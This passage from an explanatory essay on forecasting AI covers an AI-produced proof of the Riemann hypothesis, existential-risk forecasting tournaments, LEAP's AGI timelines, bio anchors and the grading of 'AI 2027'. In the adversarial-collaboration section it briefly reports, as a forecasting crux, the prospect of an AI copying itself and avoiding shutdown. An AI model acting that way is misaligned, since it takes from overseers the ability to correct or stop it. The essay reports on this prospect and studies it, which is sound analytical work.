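This does not settle whether new insights were necessary. Tao said in March 2026 that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Either AI can produce these, or the problem needed them less than people believed. The evidence so far is mixed. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told *The Economist*, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, that the quasi-Riemann proof combined many ideas people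 had already toyed with separately. At first glance, he thought the full proof had "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, said it was too early to tell how much of it was new theory. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a successor benchmark made only of unsolved problems, ranked by how important mathematicians think a solution would be. This benchmark may help to show which explanation is right.

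One panelist made the more technical objection that developers train models to reason by rewarding correct answers, so they need problems whose answers someone can mark, and nobody can mark work that is beyond every expert. This is an obstacle in many fields, but mathematics has Lean, a proof checker that can verify a proof no person understands. Some panelists with high forecasts had given this as a reason for optimism.

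Almost nobody seems to have forecast how much computing a company would spend on one problem. Brown had said in August that OpenAI had not spent a lot on each problem and could push much further. A month later, the company ran thousands of agents on Navier–Stokes at an estimated cost of about $15 million, according to Arab48's *إنجاز "أوبن إيه آي" الرياضي يثير قلق علماء الرياضيات* (2026). That is 7,500 times the computing bill for August's ten solutions, and the model was also better. Anyone who judged AI's abilities by its failures in August was judging only what it could do cheaply. OpenAI also began the effort because of a rumour about a competitor, which nobody could have predicted from trends in test scores.

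### Who was surprised

Anyone since 2000 could have asked when the Riemann hypothesis would be proved, and many people had, so the proof was a grey swan for most forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, reports that the Metaculus forecast put the proof in the 2040s as late as July 2026 and in 2035 a week before the announcement. He adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. This delay in updating is the sticky information that Mankiw and his co-authors found among households, and in 2026 a forecast could become outdated within weeks.

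Out-of-date information doesn't explain all of it. Tao made his remark about 2050 after the quasi-Riemann result, and few people follow the subject more closely. His remark was a passing estimate without a probability, so nobody can score it. *Understanding AI* reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, even though they knew that one had just been solved. Keating had not expected to see even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime, and he called the full proof "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

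Some experts were still surprised. Hairer and his colleagues expected Navier–Stokes to be next, but Córdoba, whose method the AI had used, told Scientific American that he was "a little bit in shock" (*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*). Colva Roney-Dougal, who heads pure mathematics at St Andrews, said in September that three months earlier she had expected nothing exceptional from AI in the near term.

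A few people at the AI companies knew about the result before the public did. Alpöge dates his proof of a more general version of the hypothesis to November 16. He hinted at the result to Anthropic's chief executive before the company's stock market launch, but waited until the day after the launch to publish. For about four days, the proof existed while the public forecast date for one was still nine years away.

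Some outsiders had also expected the proof, or appeared to. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet Litt $200 at even odds that there would be a proof by the end of 2026, and won. That bet makes sense only for someone who thinks a proof is more than 50% likely, so Schwartz held a very unusual view. Litt's side of the bet is consistent with any probability below 50%. In July 2026, an X user called Myk wrote that the hypothesis would fall on November 21, which turned out to be the day the checkers confirmed the proof. But the same post said that Gödel's theorems, proved in 1931, would collapse the following February. The post was closer to fiction than to a forecast, and people remember it because one of its dates was right.

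Some less exotic forecasts were also optimistic. In a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, the probability for the years 2025 to 2029 was at one point 55%. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave a probability of at least 50% by 2030. The events of 2026 came early for these forecasters, but within the range they had considered.

Whether the proof had the large effect that a black swan requires depends on which effects are considered. *The Economist* expects no immediate practical use for it, but mathematicians are already wondering what work will be left for them. Within about a week, traders raised the price of a bet that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%, multiplying the odds by about 19. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. The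 traders had just seen one famous problem solved far earlier than expected, but a different problem may need different ideas, and OpenAI's successes in August came alongside failed attempts on other major problems.

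## The unresolved dispute over how far AI will go

Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis will be proved can be scored once mathematicians confirm a proof. It may take decades to score forecasts of whether AI will outperform people at nearly all mental work, or whether it will then destroy humanity. On the second question, well-informed people give probabilities that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The Forecasting Research Institute has run several projects to test whether argument or new evidence narrows these disagreements.

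### Four months of argument

The XPT, which produced the forecasts of test scores and clean energy described earlier, was mainly about threats to humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes its stages. Participants first made forecasts on their own. Superforecasters then discussed them with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups argued again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament and could earn bonuses for persuasive arguments.

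The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median probabilities by 2100.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. When the institute asked a few participants again in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most gave similar answers.

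Some of the reasons the dispute went unresolved were practical. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster worried about AI. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Many superforecasters he met suspected that recent AI progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with a man who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect, but became less sure of this after McCluskey pointed him to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. Other participants recalled waiting more than a week for replies to their written comments. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

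Ideal Bayesians who shared a prior would have converged, as Aumann's theorem requires. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest the less flattering explanation that participants may have looked for evidence that supported their existing views, especially if they expected no embarrassing result in the near future. They also point out that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate is the better evidence of bias, because anyone who sincerely expects AI to be fairly harmless until it becomes very capable would also make ordinary short-range forecasts.

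About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. The experts' higher estimates might therefore come from their knowledge of AI, from the people they spend time with, or from whatever drew them to the subject.

### Whose long-range forecasts to trust

The organisers had hoped that short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports near-zero correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and estimates of each long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

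The extinction forecasts will hardly help settle the dispute either. If AI causes extinction by 2100, almost no one will be left to compare them. If it doesn't, the outcome will favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1, because they gave it a 99.62% chance and the AI experts gave it 97%.

A question that resolves sooner is more informative. In the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the experts gave a 9% chance. The evidence would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't.

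As a substitute for waiting for outcomes, the organisers also paid participants for predicting one another's answers. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of every risk. They may have been better forecasters in general, but predicting what other people think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do, and superforecasters had often worked together before.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than who answers it. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, such as death from lightning, the median was one in 15 million. An employee of the institute thought the wording affected the tournament's participants less, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but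 even an effect a thousand times smaller would be larger than the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

### A search for the deciding question

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics worked together for eight weeks. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by effective altruists and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31.

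The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard during the project.

Each side could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the failure. The two sides then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. A good crux had to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments, said that such a demonstration would make them more worried, while the worried group said that years of progress without one would reassure them. Even so, the institute expects the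 answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

Better cruxes are hard to find, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a worried forecaster gives catastrophe a 25% chance, a sceptic gives it 0.1%, and both think a certain warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing by 2030. The worried forecaster would raise her estimate to 35% if the sign appeared and lower it to 15% if it did not. The average of those two estimates is still 25%, as it must be for anyone who updates consistently. The sceptic's average likewise stays at 0.1%, so neither can expect the gap between them to shrink.

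The result is different if the two forecasters disagree about how likely the warning sign is. Suppose the worried forecaster thinks the sign is 90% likely to appear and would lower her forecast to 10% if it didn't. A sceptic who thinks the sign is only 10% likely will expect her forecast to end up near 12%. A useful crux therefore requires disagreement about the near future, but in the XPT, the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-range questions.

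### What they disagreed about

Both sides thought powerful AI would probably come, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

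Over a thousand years, their forecasts were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. These outcomes are broader than extinction alone, so the longer period explains only part of the convergence. Still, people who see a 30% chance of AI ending very badly for humanity are sceptical mainly about the timing. Many of the sceptics regarded their own estimates as worryingly high.

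The remaining differences were about how the world usually works. The sceptics started from the view that the world tends to change slowly, and they doubted that even an advanced AI could easily kill everybody. The worried group started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments.

A reader of the results thought this last habit was the worried group's weakness. Long arguments about the future are usually wrong, he wrote, and if people with good forecasting records aren't persuaded by an argument, it is probably not good enough to be an exception. Another reader had pointed out that anyone who predicts an unprecedented event needs a theoretical argument, while a sceptic only has to say that it has never happened. The sceptics' starting point is the sensible default for most claims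 about the future, but the turkey relied on the same default, and the superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions with plenty of precedents.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI specialists and found that those who knew least about the basic concepts of AI safety were also the least worried. This suggests that some people dismiss the danger because they have not encountered the arguments. However, the survey cannot show that learning the concepts causes worry, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn them. The adversarial collaboration is a better test, and the sceptics in it learned the arguments without becoming noticeably more worried.

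### A panel that answers every month

LEAP, which began in June 2025, follows the same people over time instead of asking them to persuade each other. Murphy and colleagues recruited 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and people who work on policy. The panel also includes superforecasters and members of the public. Each month, participants answer a new set of questions, usually by giving a median and a 25th and 75th percentile, and explain their reasoning. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

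Panelists state how unsure they are, so Murphy and her co-authors could split the variation in their forecasts in the way described for economic forecasts. Across the questions, forecaster uncertainty accounted for 49% of the total variation and disagreement between forecasters for 51%. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average, so the disagreement is not between professions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that even people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

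The even split suggests that panelists are too confident in their own views. If a panelist trusted her colleagues as much as herself, she would adopt the panel's combined distribution. Its standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of a typical member's own forecast (√(1/0.49) ≈ 1.4). Most panelists evidently think their colleagues know less than they do, which is the attitude Cowen and Hanson criticized.

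Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found a more extreme case of overconfidence. In late 2024 he asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On a question about how an AI system would rank against people in a programming contest, the intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible result lies inside more than half of them, even though anyone could have answered "0 to 100%". These readers were therefore badly calibrated as a group, whatever the result. Carlini saw the same overconfidence in people who expect AI to take everyone's job and in people who think it is a fad. The AI Digest's participants did much better with their 80% intervals for 2025, perhaps because they were forecasting only a year ahead.

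### The argument over LEAP's scenarios

One of LEAP's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

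Critics objected that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, leaving no option for anyone who expected less. The researchers answered that they had asked only which scenario would match best, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow one. The slow scenario has turned out to be too cautious in one respect. In that scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which has not been true of mathematics since the spring of 2026.

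A more serious objection was that the researchers had asked panelists what share of LEAP's panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but first reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from a forecast that she has a 55% chance of winning. A panelist who was sure that 30% of her colleagues would choose "slow" and one who thought this barely more likely than not would both have answered 30%. The researchers accepted the objection and changed the wording of their results in December 2025.

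### What experts expected in 2026

LEAP returned to the larger question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that most of LEAP's members would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the likely date if so.

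| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Median date, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

The experts' median date of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065, leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not come this century. Including it gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date, 2042, for machines that do every task better than people, even though that standard is more demanding than LEAP's definition of AGI.

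New evidence has moved the panel more than argument moved the earlier groups. In mid-2025, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale from the writer Nate Silver that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. When it repeated the question nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, among people who answered both times. The gap between the two groups shrank by about half because the superforecasters' average rose more. The public's answers hardly changed. The scale does not measure extinction risk, so these results do not show that the groups are converging on that question.

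The superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on some measures. METR estimates the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete with 80% success, measured by the time a human expert needs to do them. When the spring survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. The experts also expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos. The record would need to double less than one and a half more times to reach eight hours.

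Sarma and his co-authors find that predicted dates for AGI have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and they treat the agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal than any one method provides. But the methods are less independent than they seem, because the researchers, traders and modellers have all watched the same AI systems improve and could all be overreacting to the same two or three years of progress.

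### A good model with a late date

In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of AGI known as "biological anchors". Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains how it worked. GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, had taken about 10^23 calculations to train. Cotra made five guesses at how many calculations AGI would take, some based on the computing capacity of the human brain, and gave each a weight. She then estimated the growth of companies' "effective compute", the number of calculations they can afford multiplied by how efficiently their methods use each one. From this growth rate, she calculated when companies would close the gap between GPT-3 and AGI, with a median date in the early 2050s.

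Many of her contemporaries doubted that more computing power would lead to much better AI, but so far it has. Her forecasts of how much companies would spend and how cheap chips would become were also fairly accurate. Her main error was underestimating how quickly methods would become more efficient. She assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later estimated about 200%, or a tripling each year.

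Suppose AGI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as GPT-3 had. Epoch AI estimates that the number of calculations available for training grows 3.6-fold a year. If methods also improve 1.3-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.7-fold a year, and a trillionfold increase takes 18 years. If methods improve threefold a year, it takes fewer than 12. Underestimating how fast methods improve can therefore make a forecast about six years too late. Cotra also assumed slower growth in other ways. For example, she didn't account for companies making their training runs longer.

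Cotra had written that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She then assumed slower progress for AGI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow task with a clear score. Later research suggested that efficiency instead improves faster on the hardest tasks, because researchers have already found most of the savings for easy targets such as matching an old system.

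In 2023, Tom Davidson updated the model to include the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra had already moved her own estimate to about 2040 by 2022. Astral Codex Ten calls the original date no longer plausible. This is a judgment about the model's inputs, since AGI has not arrived and LEAP's experts still give even odds of it arriving by a similar date. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year and AGI has still not arrived by 2040, the larger error will have been in the guesses about how much computing it needs.

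### How the fast forecasts have done

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast of very fast progress. In it, AI systems take over all programming at a leading company early in 2027, speed up the company's research and become far more capable than people by the end of that year.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's early numerical predictions with events. In February they concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they revised this to about 75%. The transition that the scenario predicted for 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at the 65% pace, or from about mid-2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%. They expected it somewhat later than the 65% pace implied, because they thought growth in computing and staff would slow.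 In February, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of programming was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

The single percentage covers some large differences:

- **Behind.** The scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of repairing real software, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's value reached $500 billion about four months late. AI was also speeding up AI research less than predicted.
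- **Ahead.** OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, compared with a forecast of $18 billion.
- **Disputed.** On the length of software tasks, progress was at 104% of the pace in the authors' model but only 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The average depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, but averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% in February. They graded their own predictions, though they published every prediction and result. Their grade mainly covers the part of the scenario that resembles ordinary trend extrapolation. The extreme part, in which AI research speeds itself up within months, is set mostly in 2027.

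Todd, whose ranking of forecasters put company leaders closest to the truth, gives a rule of thumb for reading them. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. He puts the pace at 70 to 90% of the scenario's, which makes *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. Some of the forecasts he compared were:

| Measure | Other forecasters | Todd | What happened |
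|---|---|---|---|
| Software task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Mostly well below 23% | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $225 billion for leading AI companies | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by July |

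Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI might come by 2030, so his conclusion that nearly everyone underestimated the pace of progress fits his own view, although he includes his own failures. The comparison also covers only 18 months of fast progress, which favours optimists, just as the years around 2020 favoured pessimists about driverless cars. Company leaders' statements rarely have resolution criteria, so scoring them takes more judgment than scoring a survey.

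Success in forecasting AI's technical progress may not carry over to social and political questions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves as they reasoned, and then act as agents. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate ideological networks, which largely failed to appear. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete. Nardo thinks that politics and the economy will increasingly determine AI's effects on the world, and that nobody can forecast either by extending a line on a graph.

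### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer the best-developed alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They do not deny that AI is improving quickly, but they distinguish between inventing better methods, making useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. In their view, adoption is slow because companies have to rearrange their work, and because laws and safety standards rightly hold back unproven systems. Electric motors took about forty years to raise productivity much because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around them. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, which would give societies time to adapt.

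The economic record so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Todd, who expects much more from AI than they do, agrees that it has had no large effect on GDP or employment. By his figures, AI assisted 5.7% of American work at the end of 2025. Even if it had done that work instantly and freed the time for equally valuable work, output would have risen by only about 6%. If it saved a more realistic share of the time, such as a quarter, the gain would be between 1% and 2%. A test score can therefore rise from 2% to 94% while the economy barely changes. Driverless taxis have also been slow to become common after they first worked.

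But the evidence also fits the early part of a fast transition, since *AI 2027* did not predict an economic upheaval by 2026 either. Adoption has also been faster than forecasters expected, exceeding the 4% of work that most of LEAP's panelists thought AI would assist by the end of 2025. The median expert expects 18% by 2030, which would require growth of about 26% a year from the actual 2025 figure.

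The two sides disagree most clearly about AI research. A hospital or a bank may need years to adopt a new system, but an AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training. If AI can do most of the work of improving AI, the usual obstacles to adoption will not slow those improvements much, and very capable systems could exist before most offices have changed how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that progress still depends on experiments in the real world, and that an intelligent system gains power only if people give it access and control. Their point about experiments is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, than for medicine.

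Narayanan is also one of the researchers behind LEAP, and Sarma and his co-authors list the speed of adoption among the main causes of disagreement about AGI. People on both sides could therefore agree on better indicators. The share of AI research that AI does would be more informative than another test score, while GDP would be a lagging indicator.

### Whether AGI would be a black swan

In *AGI as a Black Swan Event*, McAleese (2022) suggests that the creation of AGI could be improbable, unpredictable and extremely consequential. If so, forecasts of its date deserve little trust, and past technologies are a poor guide to its effects. A commenter objected that people had been predicting AGI "for ages", though not its exact form or timing. McAleese had partly anticipated this objection in the essay, where he calls AGI a known unknown and says that black swans are usually unknown unknowns.

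The commenter is right about the arrival of AGI itself. A typical LEAP expert gives AGI an 80% chance this century, and nobody can be completely surprised by something they think will probably happen. For these experts, AGI would not even be a grey swan. A century without AGI would come closer to being a black swan, because Taleb also counts cases where a highly expected event fails to happen.

The date AGI arrives could still surprise most people. The superforecasters of 2022 gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance, so its arrival by then would be a severe shock to them, but it would roughly match the forecast in *AI 2027*. Staff at the company that built it would know first, as Alpöge did with the Riemann proof. Afterwards the date would look predictable, because forecasters have named nearly every year from 2026 to 2100 and someone will have been right. The dated forecasts from LEAP will be useful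 then, since they record how few people had expected that year.

McAleese is more convincing about the effects. He points out that "AGI" covers many possible systems with different strengths, and that a detailed story about what one would do is less likely to be true than it sounds. LEAP's experts are much less certain about the size of AI's effects than about its arrival. For 2040, they give a 35% chance that AI will be as important as electricity, 24% that it will be as important as agriculture and 11% that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Extinction is a grey swan for people who give it a 0.38% or 3% chance. A consequence that none of the panels thought to ask about would be a black swan.
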